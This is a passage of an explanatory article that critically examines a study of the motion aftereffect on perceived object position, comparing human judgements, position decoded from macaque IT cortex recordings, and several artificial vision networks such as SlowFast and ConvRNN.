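The human result is probably right, mainly because earlier laboratory studies that compared each observer with themselves found the same effect. On its own, the online experiment is good evidence for the direction of the shift but weaker evidence for its exact size. The direction matters more for the comparison with IT cortex.

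## Did the position signal in the monkeys' brains shift too?

Yes, it shifted in the same direction as people's judgements. The position that Yakubovskaya and colleagues decoded from IT cortex was 0.84 degrees further right after leftward stripes than after rightward ones, compared with a difference of 0.33 degrees in people's clicks. However, most of the change came after the rightward stripes, and small eye movements could account for some of it.

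### What kind of position does IT cortex carry?

In 2016, Hong and colleagues found that decoders could estimate an object's position better from activity in IT cortex than from activity in V4, the stage before it. They recorded from both areas while monkeys looked at objects that varied randomly in position, size and pose. IT also gave better estimates of size and pose. The position result may seem surprising, because a neuron that responds to faces is more useful for recognition if it responds to a face anywhere in view.

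This seems odd, because V4 is much more like a map of the retina than IT is, but the cluttered backgrounds probably explain it. A V4 neuron responds to edges and textures in its own part of the picture, whether they belong to a bear or to the hillside behind it, so it is hard to pick out the bear from a weighted sum of V4 responses. The brain has separated the two more fully by the time the signals reach IT. However, *Orthogonal neural representations support perceptual judgments of natural stimuli* reports that V4 already represents an object's position separately from several features of the background.

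None of this shows which kind of position IT carries. IT could separate a bear from the hillside and still be signaling the bear's place on the retina, and many IT neurons do depend on that place. Lehky, Peng and colleagues (2008), in *Spatial Modulation of Primate Inferotemporal Responses by Eye Position*, showed simple shapes at three places on the screen while macaques looked at a central spot. Of 143 neurons, nearly all in the front part of IT, 62% responded differently depending on where the shape fell. On average, those neurons fired 67% more for the best place than for the worst. However, *Spatiofeatural receptive field modeling of primate IT cortex neurons* reports that the receptive fields of face-selective sites move depending on the type of picture.

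IT also has information about where the eyes are pointing, which the retina alone can't provide. In a second part of their experiment, Lehky and colleagues had the monkeys look directly at the shape, wherever it was, so that it always fell on the centre of the retina while the eyes pointed in different directions. More than 40% of the neurons responded differently depending on where the eyes pointed.

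The effect of eye direction on firing could help the brain work out where a shape is relative to the head. Suppose a neuron fires 20 times a second for a shape just right of the centre of gaze, rising to 24 when the eyes point right and falling to 16 when they point left (invented numbers). Its firing depends on both the shape's place on the retina and the direction of the eyes, which neuroscientists call a gain field. A weighted sum over many such neurons can estimate the shape's location relative to the head. Lehky and colleagues showed that IT has the signals needed for this calculation, but not that the brain carries it out there.

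The evidence is more direct for orientation than for position. For *Object representation in a gravitational reference frame*, Emonds, Srinath and colleagues sat macaques in a chair that tilted 25 degrees to either side. The eyes roll back by only about 6 degrees to compensate, so an upright object's image on the retina turned by 38 degrees between the two tilts. Of 52 IT neurons with consistent preferences for an object's orientation, 33 kept the same preference relative to gravity, 11 kept it relative to the retina and 8 fitted both. In another experiment, the monkeys sat upright and only the ground and horizon in the picture tilted. Many neurons' preferences followed the tilted ground even though the monkeys' sense of balance registered no tilt, so a misleading visual cue can change how IT neurons respond.

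Emonds and colleagues also trained linear decoders to judge whether two responses came from the same orientation. Using the same 89 neurons, the decoders were right 97% of the time for orientation relative to gravity and 98% for orientation relative to the retina. One population can therefore carry both, and the weights determine which one a decoder reads out. This complicates the York experiment, because its decoder was trained on pictures shown without stripes, when retinal and perceived position agree, so the training did not favor either one. If IT carries both kinds of position, the decoded position after the stripes would be a blend of the two.

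### The recordings

The York group implanted two or three electrode arrays in each monkey's IT cortex. Each array is a four-millimetre square with 96 electrodes, 0.4 millimetres apart. Most of the data are multiunit, meaning the group counted spikes from whichever neurons were near an electrode's tip, so "recording sites" is a more accurate term than "neurons". For decoding, they kept sites whose responses to the pictures were consistent from one half of the trials to the other. The preprint gives the cut-off as a correlation of 0.2 in several places and 0.7 in another.

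The paper is also inconsistent about how many monkeys took part. The section on subjects lists two adult male rhesus macaques, but the passage on eye tracking refers to four. The 2024 poster by Yakubovskaya and colleagues mentions three, with 192 sites in the adaptation test. The number matters because the group pooled the sites and reported a single result. Studies with two monkeys usually show the effect in each one, since one unusual animal could otherwise produce the whole result.

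The group counted spikes from 70 to 170 milliseconds after the picture appeared. Signals take time to reach IT (Lehky and colleagues measured an average delay of 92 milliseconds in their neurons), so this window covers the main response to the picture.

Unlike the human participants, the monkeys had a 300-millisecond blank between the stripes and the picture, and the preprint describes no thirty-second introduction for them. Both differences should have weakened the monkeys' adaptation. But the stripes moved in the same direction in every trial of a recording session, so adaptation may have built up over the session.

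### A decoder that never saw the stripes

The group's way of fitting the decoder, with its penalty on large weights, is called ridge regression. It has an exact formula for the weights:

w = (XᵀX + αI)⁻¹ Xᵀy

X holds the responses, with a row for each training picture and a column for each site. The list y holds the objects' true positions, α is the strength of the penalty, and I is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. (Responses and positions both count from their averages.) With only one site, the formula becomes

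w = Σxy / (Σx² + α)

If Σxy is 20 and Σx² is 40, the weight is 0.5 without a penalty and 0.4 with α = 10. Because the penalty shrinks the weight, the decoder tends to place objects closer to the average position than they really are. For each decoder, the group chose whichever of five α values between 0.01 and 100 worked best within the training pictures.

The decoder had to keep its weights from the trials without stripes, because a new decoder fitted to the responses recorded after the stripes, with the true positions as targets, would have learned to correct for any effect of the stripes. Its estimates would have been right on average even if the neurons' responses had changed a great deal.

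Before decoding, the group also standardised the responses across sites, so that every response pattern had the same average and spread. If all sites fired 20% less after the stripes, this step would cancel the drop. A shift in decoded position must therefore come from some sites changing more than others.

Without stripes, the decoded positions correlated with the true ones at roughly 0.6 to 0.7. This is high enough to show that IT carries information about position, but individual estimates could be far off. In 2024 the group reported a correlation above 0.7, using about 500 sites and a larger set of 640 pictures.

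### The size of the shift

The figures below are average shifts over the 40 pictures, measured from the positions decoded without stripes. As before, negative horizontal shifts are to the left and positive vertical shifts are downward.

| | After rightward stripes | After leftward stripes |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal shift | −0.71° | +0.14° |
| Standard deviation across pictures | 0.80° | 0.85° |
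| Horizontal test | t = −5.52, p < 0.001 | t = 0.98, p = 0.33 |
| Vertical shift | +0.16° | −0.055° |
| Vertical test | t = 1.03, p = 0.31 | t = −0.33, p = 0.74 |

The left-minus-right difference averages 0.84 degrees across the 40 pictures, with a standard deviation of 0.84, which gives a t of about 6. If the values follow a bell curve, the position signal shifted in the direction the illusion predicts for about 34 of the pictures. The group repeated the analysis with random subsets of 10 to 110 sites, and the average shift was in the same direction as people's.

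The two directions of motion had very unequal effects. Taken alone, the result for leftward stripes is no evidence of a shift. One can split the two results into a shift of 0.425 degrees opposite to the stripes' motion and an extra 0.285 degrees to the left whichever way the stripes moved.

The shared part could have many causes, because trials with stripes differed from trials without them in more than motion. For example, the sites had already been responding to a high-contrast pattern for three seconds. The position of the electrodes may also matter. Lehky and colleagues found that IT neurons tend to prefer objects in the half of the visual field opposite their own hemisphere. If most of the York sites were in one hemisphere, a change in their responsiveness might push every estimate towards the same side. If so, the left-minus-right difference is the better measure, since the shared part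 cancels. But it's also possible that these sites adapted more to rightward motion. The group found that individual sites were not equally sensitive to both directions.

The difference is two and a half times as large as in people, and the mismatch is probably worse than it looks. When an object moves by one degree, the decoded position moves by less, because the decoder is cautious. On average it moves by about

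r × (spread of decoded positions / spread of true positions)

where r is the correlation between the two. For a decoder like this one, the ratio in brackets should lie somewhere between r and 1. With r between 0.6 and 0.7, the decoded position would move by about 0.4 to 0.7 degrees for each degree of real movement. So if the monkeys saw objects displaced by 0.33 degrees, as people did, and IT simply carried that perceived position, the decoded difference should have been somewhere between 0.13 and 0.23 degrees. The group found at least three and a half times as much.

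Perhaps the illusion is stronger in monkeys. Or the stripes may have changed the sites' responses in ways that have little to do with where the object seems to be, and the decoder converted these changes into position anyway. In that case, the results agree with those from people only in direction, and with just two directions of motion, an unrelated change would have had an even chance of going the right way. The 2024 poster describes stripes moving in four directions and a bias opposite to the motion (p < 0.0001), which would be harder to get by luck.

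### What changed in the population

During the three seconds of stripes, the average response in IT fell. When the pictures then appeared, some sites preferred almost the same ones as before, while the preferences of others had changed a lot. This is not surprising. *IT Duration Coding Reflects Stimulus History, and Video ANNs Qualitatively Approximate This* (Chuaqui, Dunnhofer and Kar, 2026), a talk from the same laboratory, cites recent evidence that IT responds differently to a still image depending on what came before it.

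To compare whole patterns of activity, Yakubovskaya and colleagues used a measure called centered kernel alignment (CKA). Imagine a table with 40 rows and 40 columns that gives, for every pair of pictures, how similarly the recording sites respond to them. Two bears in similar poses might get a high value, and a bear and a plane a low one. CKA compares the table from one condition with the table from another. It is 1 if they match apart from an overall change of scale, and lower the less they have in common. In its usual form,

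CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y are matrices of the responses in the two conditions, with a row for each picture and a column for each site. The average of each column is subtracted from its entries, and ‖ ‖ means the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

Neurons are noisy, so even two recordings of the same condition would not give a CKA of 1. The group estimated a ceiling, the highest CKA expected given the noise, by comparing random halves of the trials within each condition. The CKA between responses without stripes and responses after rightward stripes was 0.36, against a ceiling of 0.56. For leftward stripes it was 0.32, against a ceiling of 0.37.

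Rightward stripes therefore seem to have changed the pattern of responses by more than noise would. The evidence for leftward stripes is weak, because the gap is only 0.05 and the low ceiling means the data were noisy. The preprint gives no significance test for either gap.

The change in CKA and the shift in position are less closely connected than the group suggests by presenting the first as the groundwork for the second. Suppose that after the stripes one site fires five more spikes a second for every picture. All the decoded positions then move by roughly the same amount, but CKA stays the same, because subtracting each site's average removes the extra five spikes. The average shift depends almost entirely on changes of this kind. CKA detects changes that differ from picture to picture, which move some decoded positions left and others right. The large standard deviations in the table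 show that there were many of these changes too.

Yakubovskaya and colleagues describe the effect of the stripes as a bias rather than an increase in noise. They base this on the agreement between positions decoded from random halves of the trials. For horizontal position, the correlation was 0.81 without stripes, 0.77 after leftward stripes and 0.67 after rightward ones. The decoder still worked, but the correlation dropped noticeably after rightward stripes, the condition that produced the large shift.

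### Could the monkeys' eyes have moved?

Yakubovskaya and colleagues argue that changes in retinal input can't explain the shift, because the test picture was identical in every condition. But an identical picture on the screen produces identical retinal input only if the monkeys' eyes point in the same direction each time.

As with the online participants, if the monkeys' eyes followed the stripes, the bear's image would have moved the opposite way on the retina. A decoder that estimates only retinal location would then shift its estimate too. Gaze drift could therefore produce the result that the group attributes to the illusion, even in a brain area that carries no information about perceived position.

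The monkeys did have to look within a square window that extended one degree either side of the centre, and the software aborted a trial if their eyes strayed by more than two degrees. These limits catch large eye movements, but they are wide compared with the size of the effect. Lehky and colleagues allowed only half a degree.

If the decoded position moves by 0.4 to 0.7 degrees for each degree of real movement, eye drift would have to shift the image by about 1.2 to 2.1 degrees between the two directions of motion to explain the whole difference of 0.84 degrees. That is 0.6 to 1.05 degrees each way. These are the preprint's degrees, each a sixteenth of the picture's width. If the picture was 16 degrees wide, the average gaze would have had to sit more than halfway to the edge of the window, or right at it, in opposite directions for the two kinds of stripes. This seems unlikely for trained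 animals that had a 300-millisecond blank in which to correct their gaze. If the picture was only 8 degrees wide, as another passage in the preprint suggests, the drift needed falls to between 0.3 and 0.5 degrees each way, which is much more plausible.

Gaze could also affect the neurons less directly. IT responds most strongly to whatever is at the centre of gaze. *Object recognition in primates* (Quaia and Krauzlis, 2024) cites studies in which moving a small object as little as two degrees from the centre greatly reduced the response. The York objects were mostly larger, so a drift of a fraction of a degree would probably have had a milder effect. The eye-position signals that Lehky and colleagues found could also contribute, although the team measured those signals with gaze shifts of at least two degrees.

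The vertical result doesn't help with any of this, for the same reason as in people. The four directions in the 2024 poster don't help either, because the eyes can also follow stripes up and down.

It would help to compare where the monkeys were looking, on average, when the picture appeared after each kind of stripes. The preprint does not report this comparison, although the group must have the recordings. The group could also repeat the decoding using only trials in which gaze was within, say, a quarter of a degree of the square. If the shift stayed the same, gaze would no longer be a serious worry. Reviewers may well have asked for such a check before *Current Biology* published the study in October, so the journal version may include one. In Neuroscience News's account of the published study, Yakubovskaya makes the same argument as the preprint, that the position signal shifted "even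 though the image itself had not changed".

### Separate sessions

The group tested rightward and leftward stripes in separate recording sessions, which kept adaptation to one direction from affecting trials with the other. But recordings from implanted electrodes change over time, because an electrode can move slightly and pick up different neurons, and an animal can be more alert one day than the next.

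Standardising the responses removes changes that affect all sites equally, but not changes in particular sites. Suppose a site with a weight of 0.05 happens to respond 4 units more to every picture in the leftward sessions. The decoded positions in those sessions would all move 0.2 degrees to the right, regardless of any effect of the stripes. Across a hundred sites, most of these errors cancel, but not all. The t-tests can't detect the problem, just as they couldn't detect an unusual participant in the online experiment. How serious it is depends on the number of sessions for each direction, which the preprint's methods section does not give.

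The vertical result is more useful against this objection than against gaze drift, because random changes in the electrodes should disturb vertical estimates about as much as horizontal ones. The vertical estimates for the two stripe directions differed by about 0.2 degrees, a quarter of the horizontal difference. Suppose random changes between sessions were the only cause, were equally large on both axes and followed a bell curve. A horizontal difference at least four times the vertical one, and in the direction of the illusion, would then occur about one time in twelve. This weakens the objection but doesn't rule it out. The group could have addressed it directly by including some trials without stripes in every session to give each day its own baseline.

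### Did IT produce the shift or receive it?

Suppose the shift is real and eye movements had little to do with it. Yakubovskaya and colleagues conclude that it "rules out" the idea that IT's position signals simply reflect a retinotopic map passed on from earlier areas. It does rule out a map that stays fixed whatever the animal has been watching. But the earlier maps may not be fixed. Sundberg and colleagues found that position signals in V4 shift with motion, and V4 supplies much of IT's input. Whitney (2020), in a summary of work on how the brain codes position, describes brain-imaging evidence that motion affects position coding as early as V1. (This fits awkwardly with the imaging study that McGraw and Roach cite, in which the map in V1 did not change.)

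IT could therefore receive a position signal that motion has already distorted and pass it on unchanged. Some contribution from outside IT is likely, because rightward and leftward gratings contain the same bars with the same spacing. A neuron fatigued only by the pattern would be equally fatigued after both. For the two directions to have opposite effects, something must distinguish them, and the visual system's best-known mechanisms for detecting direction are in MT and the areas that feed it.

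Yakubovskaya and colleagues suggest that the distortion could come from weakened input from MT by way of V4, interactions among neurons within IT, or feedback from the frontal or parietal lobes. To tell these apart, they propose silencing MT or V4 during adaptation and recording from several areas at once. Where the distortion began doesn't affect whether IT carries perceived position, but it matters a good deal to anyone who wants to build the same effect into a machine, because an artificial counterpart of IT alone might lack the part that produces it.

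The group also doubts that people's answers come directly from a signal like the one in IT. The stripes shifted people's average click but barely changed the positions of the 40 objects relative to one another. In IT, the stripes also disturbed the relative positions, and the correlation between positions decoded before and after adaptation fell. Yakubovskaya and colleagues take this as a sign that areas beyond IT transform the position signal further before it affects behaviour.

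## Which AI networks were tested, and what did they do?

Yakubovskaya and colleagues tested nine artificial vision networks, and none produced a shift close to the one in people or in IT cortex. The largest left-minus-right difference they report for an unaltered network is 0.019 degrees, about a seventeenth of the human difference. But seven of the nine had no way of producing a shift, so the comparison depends mostly on the other two, SlowFast and ConvRNN.

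### The nine networks

Other laboratories had built and trained all nine. The years below are those of the papers that the preprint cites for each network.

| Network | Year | Type | Training material |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | Static, convolutional | Labelled photographs |
| VGG-16 | 2014 | Static, convolutional | Labelled photographs |
| ResNet-18 | 2016 | Static, convolutional | Labelled photographs |
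| ResNet-50 (DeepCluster) | 2018 | Static, convolutional | Photographs without labels |
| ResNet-50 (robust) | 2019 | Static, convolutional | Labelled photographs, some altered to mislead the network |
| ResNet-50 (SimCLR) | 2020 | Static, convolutional | Photographs without labels |
| ViT-L32 | 2021 | Static, transformer | Labelled photographs |
| SlowFast | 2019 | Video, convolutional | Labelled video clips of human actions |
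| ConvRNN | 2022 | Recurrent, convolutional | Labelled photographs |

The photographs come from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million pictures sorted into a thousand categories. A convolutional network applies the same small filters everywhere in the picture, so each layer's output is a grid that roughly follows the picture's layout. A vision transformer such as ViT-L32 cuts the picture into square patches and repeatedly updates the numbers for each patch using the numbers for all the others. In a recurrent network, some of a layer's output feeds back into the network at the next time step.

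The three ResNet-50 networks differ only in their training. SimCLR trains a network to give similar outputs for two altered copies of the same photograph. DeepCluster groups photographs by the features the network produces, then trains the network to predict each photograph's group. The robust version is trained on pictures with small changes calculated to cause wrong answers. The researchers included them to see whether the training method affects how much position information a network contains.

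The preprint calls its video networks "state-of-the-art", and the York University text in Neuroscience News uses the same phrase for the tested networks in general. That was no longer a good description by 2026. These are well-known research models from roughly 2012 to 2022, and none of them is a multimodal system, the kind of model behind current chatbots that handles pictures together with text. Age makes no difference for the static networks, because a static network built tomorrow would give the same result. It matters more for networks in which earlier frames can have an effect, since the group tested only two of those. (Kar (2026), in *Primate vision reveals a missing principle for robust dynamic AI*, has since compared a wider range of video networks with IT cortex, on a different question.)

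### Could the decoder find the objects?

A network that carried no information about position couldn't show a shift in position, so the group checked for this first. They decoded position from each network's responses to the pictures alone, in the same way as for the monkeys. The correlations between decoded and true positions were:

| | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
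| ResNet-18 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| ViT-L32 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| IT cortex (2016 benchmark) | 0.63 | 0.66 |

The vertical figures are higher partly because the objects are about twice as spread out vertically as horizontally, which makes high and low easier to tell apart than left and right.

ImageNet training, which trains networks to name objects, doesn't reward them for keeping track of where the objects are, but it doesn't force them to discard that information either. A bear on the left of the picture mainly activates units on the left of each layer's grid, and a weighted sum can turn that pattern into a position. This position is the bear's location in the picture, carried over from the pixels, which is the kind of signal the group wanted to rule out in IT cortex.

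ViT-L32 has 49 patches with 1,024 numbers each, or 50,176 numbers per picture, so it has plenty of features. Its weaker result may come from how transformers mix information between patches. If the numbers for a patch of hillside also reflect the bear two patches away, it is harder to locate the bear with a simple weighted sum.

The check shows that the networks' lack of the illusion isn't due to a lack of position information. It doesn't show that VGG-16 represents position better than a monkey does, because the decoder could use thousands of network units that respond identically every time, whereas the group had more than a hundred noisy recording sites in IT. Because the networks have no noise, the decoder could also detect shifts far smaller than any that would show up in monkeys or people.

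### Why a static network gives the same answer twice

For a static network, the whole procedure amounts to

estimated position = decoder(network(picture))

The stripes don't appear in this formula, so the result doesn't depend on how good these networks are or what they learned. No static network can be a complete model of IT cortex, however well it predicts IT's responses to isolated pictures. This conclusion requires only that IT's response to a picture depend on what came before it, and there was already evidence for that.

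The group then modified the static networks. Altering their features with transformations measured in IT cortex, which the group calls neuralization, produced a shift, but imitating the way neurons tire produced none because of how the group implemented it.

### Simulated fatigue

To measure fatigue in the monkeys, the group fitted a curve to each site's average response during the first second of the stripes:

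y = C × e^(−t/τ)

Here C is the starting response, t is the time since the stripes appeared, and τ (tau) is the time the response takes to fall to 37% of C. At one example site in the preprint, τ was about 1,800 milliseconds for rightward stripes and 1,990 for leftward ones. With those values, the response falls to 57% and 61% of C after one second, and to 19% and 22% after three.

The three-second figures are extrapolated, because the group fitted the curve only to the first second. The formula keeps falling towards zero, while real neurons tend to level off. The group also kept τ values only where the curve explained more than 30% of the variation in a site's response, so the values describe the sites whose responses declined in the expected way.

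They then applied the formula to the networks. They took each unit's ordinary response to a test picture as C, drew a value of τ for that unit at random from a bell curve based on the IT values, and calculated the response after a given time. They repeated the procedure 30 times with new draws.

The longer the simulated adaptation went on, the less the decoded positions resembled the original ones. The correlation fell to an average of 0.69, about the same as in IT. But the estimates after "rightward" and "leftward" adaptation were practically identical, with left-minus-right differences from −0.0002 to 0.0018 degrees in the five networks for which the group gives results (AlexNet, VGG-16, ResNet-18, ViT-L32 and the SimCLR network).

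This result was inevitable because the group never showed these networks the stripes. They assigned each unit's fatigue at random, regardless of whether rightward motion would have activated it.

Suppose a decoder uses just two units, A with a weight of +1 and B with a weight of −1 (the numbers are invented). A picture of a bear makes A respond at 6 and B at 4, so the estimated position is 6 − 4 = 2. If both units lose half their response after either adapter, the estimate becomes 3 − 2 = 1 each time. The estimate has changed, but the left-minus-right difference is zero. Now suppose instead that rightward stripes halve only A's response and leftward stripes halve only B's:

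after rightward stripes: 3 − 4 = −1

after leftward stripes: 6 − 2 = 4

The difference is now 5, in the direction that people report. It has that sign because the unit that tires after rightward motion also pushes the estimate to the right. If rightward stripes tired B and leftward stripes tired A, the bear would appear to move the wrong way. A working model of the illusion therefore has to explain this pairing as well as the fatigue.

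With random draws, A sometimes tires more than B and sometimes less, but these chance differences average out over thousands of units and 30 repetitions.

The preprint concludes that "suppression alone cannot explain" the shift. This is true of suppression that does not depend on direction, but that result is predictable without a simulation. The discussion section makes the more careful claim that what matters is how adaptation is distributed across the population.

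### Fatigue that follows activity

The group cites earlier work by Kasper Vinken, Xavier Boix and Gabriel Kreiman (2020) for its use of a decay curve. The mechanism in that work is different in an important way, because each unit's suppression depends on how active that unit has recently been. A later study that borrowed it, *Mechanisms of human dynamic object recognition revealed by sequential deep neural networks*, gives the equations, which in simplified form are

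response = f(input − β × s)

s = α × previous s + (1 − α) × previous response

The quantity s is a running record of the unit's own activity, and f replaces negative numbers with zero. In the study, α, which controls how slowly the record changes, is 0.96, and β, the strength of the suppression, is 0.7.

Suppose the stripes give unit A a steady input of 10. Its record s builds up until it matches the response, which settles at about 5.9, the value that satisfies response = 10 − 0.7 × response. If the bear then gives A an input of 6, A responds at only 6 − 0.7 × 5.9, or about 1.9. The stripes didn't drive unit B, so its s is 0 and it responds in full at 4. Each unit's s depends on its own past responses, so no one has to choose in advance which unit will weaken. The two-unit decoder now gives 1.9 − 4 = −2.1 instead of 2.

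Vinken, Boix and Kreiman found that a network with this kind of suppression reproduced several effects of adaptation on neurons, as well as aftereffects consistent with human perception. Other groups have since built on it. *Noisy models of the ventral stream reveal the impact of recurrence* adds noise and another kind of memory to the same mechanism. In *Improved sensory representations as a result of temporal adaptation*, people recognised objects faster after adapting to a pattern of visual noise, and networks with this kind of suppression came closest to matching how the benefit varied with the objects' contrast. The York preprint doesn't report testing this mechanism, although it was already available and had a good record.

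It probably wouldn't have been enough by itself in a static network, though. Units that process one frame at a time would end up almost equally suppressed after both directions of motion, as would neurons that respond only to the pattern of the stripes. (A static network with suppressed units could well produce an aftereffect of tilt, because stripes leaning left differ from stripes leaning right in every frame.) To treat the two directions of motion differently, a network has to compare frames, as SlowFast does.

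### SlowFast

The SlowFast network recognises human actions in video clips by processing each clip in two parallel streams. The Slow stream takes 8 frames and extracts what is in them, while the Fast stream takes 32 frames and detects what changes between them. Connections between the streams combine this information. The group chose SlowFast because this division loosely resembles the ventral and dorsal pathways. They recorded from a late layer of the Slow stream, treating it as the counterpart of IT cortex.

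Both streams apply convolutions over time, so a unit's response is a weighted sum over neighbouring frames as well as neighbouring places. This is enough to detect motion. For example, a unit that adds the brightness at one point in the current frame to the brightness slightly further left in the previous frame will respond more strongly to a bright stripe moving right than to one moving left. But no unit in SlowFast becomes less responsive after prolonged activity. Earlier frames can affect the estimate for a picture only by being included in the same weighted sum.

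The group fitted the decoder without stripes, as before, and then ran the network on videos that showed drifting stripes for three seconds and then the picture for a tenth of a second. The preprint mentions no blank between the stripes and the picture, which should have made any effect of the stripes easier to find than in the monkeys.

The decoder still worked well after the stripes, with a correlation of 0.95 for both directions. The left-minus-right difference averaged 0.019 degrees over the 40 pictures. On the 256-pixel grid, that is 0.3 pixels, compared with about 5 pixels for people.

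Yakubovskaya and colleagues tested whether this shift is smaller than the shift in people and in IT, and it clearly is. They don't report a test of whether it differs from zero. Calculated the same way as for people's clicks, SlowFast's standard error is 0.024/√40 = 0.0038 degrees, so its mean is about five standard errors above zero. The last column below shows the same calculation for each result and isn't from the preprint.

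| | Mean left-minus-right difference | Standard deviation across pictures | Standard errors from zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.33° | 0.23° | 9.1 |
| Monkey IT cortex | 0.84° | 0.84° | 6.3 |
| SlowFast | 0.019° | 0.024° | 5.0 |
| ConvRNN | −0.0016° | 0.0050° | −2.0 |
| ResNet-18, simulated fatigue | 0.0018° | 0.00080° | 14.2 |
| SimCLR ResNet-50, simulated fatigue | 0.0012° | 0.00075° | 10.1 |
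| VGG-16, simulated fatigue | 0.00058° | 0.00077° | 4.8 |
| ViT-L32, simulated fatigue | 0.00032° | 0.00045° | 4.5 |
| AlexNet, simulated fatigue | −0.00022° | 0.0011° | −1.3 |

SlowFast responded very slightly to the direction of the stripes, and its response shifted in the same direction as people's. If the values follow a bell curve, the response shifted that way for about 31 of the 40 pictures, compared with 34 in IT and 37 in people.

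Calling this a small version of the illusion would be a mistake, as the lower rows of the table show. The shift in ResNet-18 with simulated fatigue is tiny but 14 standard errors from zero, although the group never showed the network any stripes. It presumably comes from a small difference between the values of τ for the two directions. In a system without noise, almost any consistent difference between two conditions will be many standard errors from zero, so the size of the shift is a better guide than its statistical significance.

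SlowFast's shift is about ten times ResNet-18's, but it could still come from where the stripes stopped rather than how they moved. Stripes that drift left for three seconds end up in a different place from stripes that drift right. If the last frame of stripes blends into the response to the picture, that final position could shift the estimate. Starting the stripes from many different places would separate the two explanations, but the preprint doesn't describe such a check.

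### Was it a fair test of SlowFast?

The near-zero result may be right, but it is also uncertain, because a shift could have been lost at more than one point.

The stripes may not have reached the network as clear motion. If SlowFast takes its frames evenly from a video lasting 3.1 seconds, the Slow stream's eight frames are about 0.4 seconds apart, and only one of them shows the picture. Widely spaced frames can also make the stripes seem to move backwards, as wagon wheels sometimes do in films. This happens when the stripes move more than half a cycle between frames, which means faster than about 1.25 cycles per second for the Slow stream and about 5 for the Fast stream. The preprint gives neither the speed of the stripes nor the way the group sampled the frames.

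The network may also make little use of motion even when it is present. Richard Wildes, a computer vision researcher at York, notes in a keynote abstract in the Centre for Vision Research's *The New Vistas in Vision Research* (2023) that video networks tend to rely on what they can get from single frames. Someone holding a guitar is probably playing it, so a network can learn to give that answer without processing any movement. Wildes and colleagues made videos in which only the movement reveals the action. All 11 action-recognition networks they tested did notably worse on these than on ordinary colour videos, while people did about equally well on both. If SlowFast's later features depend mainly on the current frame, the preceding stripes should have little effect on them.

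A third worry is that the group processed the networks' responses, but not the monkeys', with a step that apparently rescales each unit so that its lowest response across the pictures becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. Suppose a unit's responses to the 40 pictures run from 2 to 6 without the stripes and from 5 to 9 after them. If the group applied the scale from the responses without stripes to both conditions, the increase of 3 remains and shifts every decoded position. If they rescaled each condition separately, both ranges become 0 to 1 and the increase disappears. Separate rescaling would therefore have removed most of an aftereffect before decoding.

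The preprint doesn't make clear whether the researchers set a new scale. The fatigue simulation is some evidence that they didn't, if it went through the same steps. The simulation shrinks all of a unit's responses by the same factor, so setting a new scale would have undone most of the fatigue, and the correlation would probably not have dropped as far as 0.69. The question is easy to settle from the code, and it matters more than anything else here because it also applies to ConvRNN.

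### ConvRNN

ConvRNN takes in one image per time step. Its layers feed back into themselves and into earlier layers, so its state at each step depends on the steps before it. The researchers who built it, including Kar, designed it to imitate the ventral pathway, with each step representing about 10 milliseconds of brain processing.

The York group ran it on 180 frames of drifting stripes, 12 grey frames, 6 frames of the test picture and 50 more grey frames. They decoded position from the average response between 100 and 200 milliseconds after the picture. The left-minus-right difference was −0.0016 degrees, about two standard errors from zero. It was in the opposite direction to the difference in people and far too small to matter.

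The preprint equates the 180 frames with three seconds, or about 17 milliseconds a frame, but the network runs at 10 milliseconds a step. At that rate, the stripes lasted 1.8 seconds and the picture 60 milliseconds. The discrepancy probably made little difference.

ConvRNN's training is a bigger limitation. The preprint's results section describes both SlowFast and ConvRNN as action-recognition models trained on video. But according to its list of networks, ConvRNN learned to recognise objects in ImageNet photographs, and its original input was a single picture repeated at every step. Its feedback connections developed to help with that task, which didn't require the network to register the direction of motion. A network that doesn't register direction can't have an aftereffect that depends on it.

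The preprint concludes that temporal convolutions and recurrence "as currently implemented" in leading action-recognition networks are not enough to produce the illusion. That claim is broader than the tests support, because it rests on one video network from 2019 and one recurrent network that isn't an action-recognition network. The tests show only that neither network, as the group ran it, shifted its position estimates by more than a small fraction of the human amount.

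### The different result in 2024

The group's 2024 conference abstract, *Motion adaptation induced object position bias in macaque IT*, reported that SlowFast showed "a similar bias" to the monkeys'. The preprint instead reports a near-zero result for SlowFast, and it doesn't cite the abstract or explain the change. The abstract also reported no bias in an ordinary ResNet-50 whose responses the group had scaled to imitate fatigue, which agrees with the 2026 simulations.

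The numbers may have changed less than the descriptions. The abstract gives no size for the bias in SlowFast, and the monkeys' bias was tested only for significance. By that standard, the 2026 shift of 0.019 degrees might also count as a "similar bias", because it runs in the right direction and is consistent across pictures. It looks negligible only when compared with the shifts of 0.33 and 0.84 degrees. If the group had already found this tiny shift in 2024 and compared sizes only later, the 2026 description is the better one.

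The group may equally have changed the experiment. The stripes moved in four directions in 2024 but only two in 2026, and the layer, the set of pictures or the scaling of the responses could also have changed. SlowFast gives a separate set of responses for each of the 8 frames in its Slow stream, and the group decoded position from each set independently. The preprint reports only one figure for the shift, without identifying the frame. A larger bias at a different frame or in a different layer would be consistent with the preprint.

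The negative result for the static networks follows from how they work, but the one for SlowFast is less certain until the group explains the difference. Reporting the shift for every frame and several layers, with and without the rescaling, would probably show what caused the 2024 result.

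## Can the illusion be put into a network, and what would produce it unaided?

Yakubovskaya and colleagues used neuralization to make three static networks show the position shift. This method alters the networks' features using changes measured in the monkeys' IT cortex. The result shows that the features can express the shift, but the shift came from the monkey data. The preprint offers several ideas for a network that would produce the shift unaided, but no working model.

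### Neuralization step by step

Call the network's features for one picture f. For VGG-16, f is a list of 25,088 numbers. The group then

1. predicted from f how the recording sites in IT would respond to the picture without stripes (A);
2. changed that prediction into a response after rightward or leftward stripes, using the measured relation between the monkeys' responses with and without them (T);
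3. translated the changed response back into network features (B);
4. applied the position decoder they had fitted to the network's original features.

In symbols, the altered features are

f′ = B T A f

and the decoded position is w · f′, the decoder's weighted sum of the altered features, with weights w. T has two versions, one for each direction of motion. (Each step also adds a constant, which the formula leaves out.)

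Forty pictures are too few for ordinary regression to choose 25,088 weights sensibly for each recording site, so the group used partial least squares regression. This method condenses the inputs into a few weighted sums (eight in this study), chosen to vary with the outputs as strongly as possible, and predicts the outputs from those sums. The group also used 20-fold cross-validation, leaving out two pictures at a time, fitting everything on the other 38 and altering the features of the two left out.

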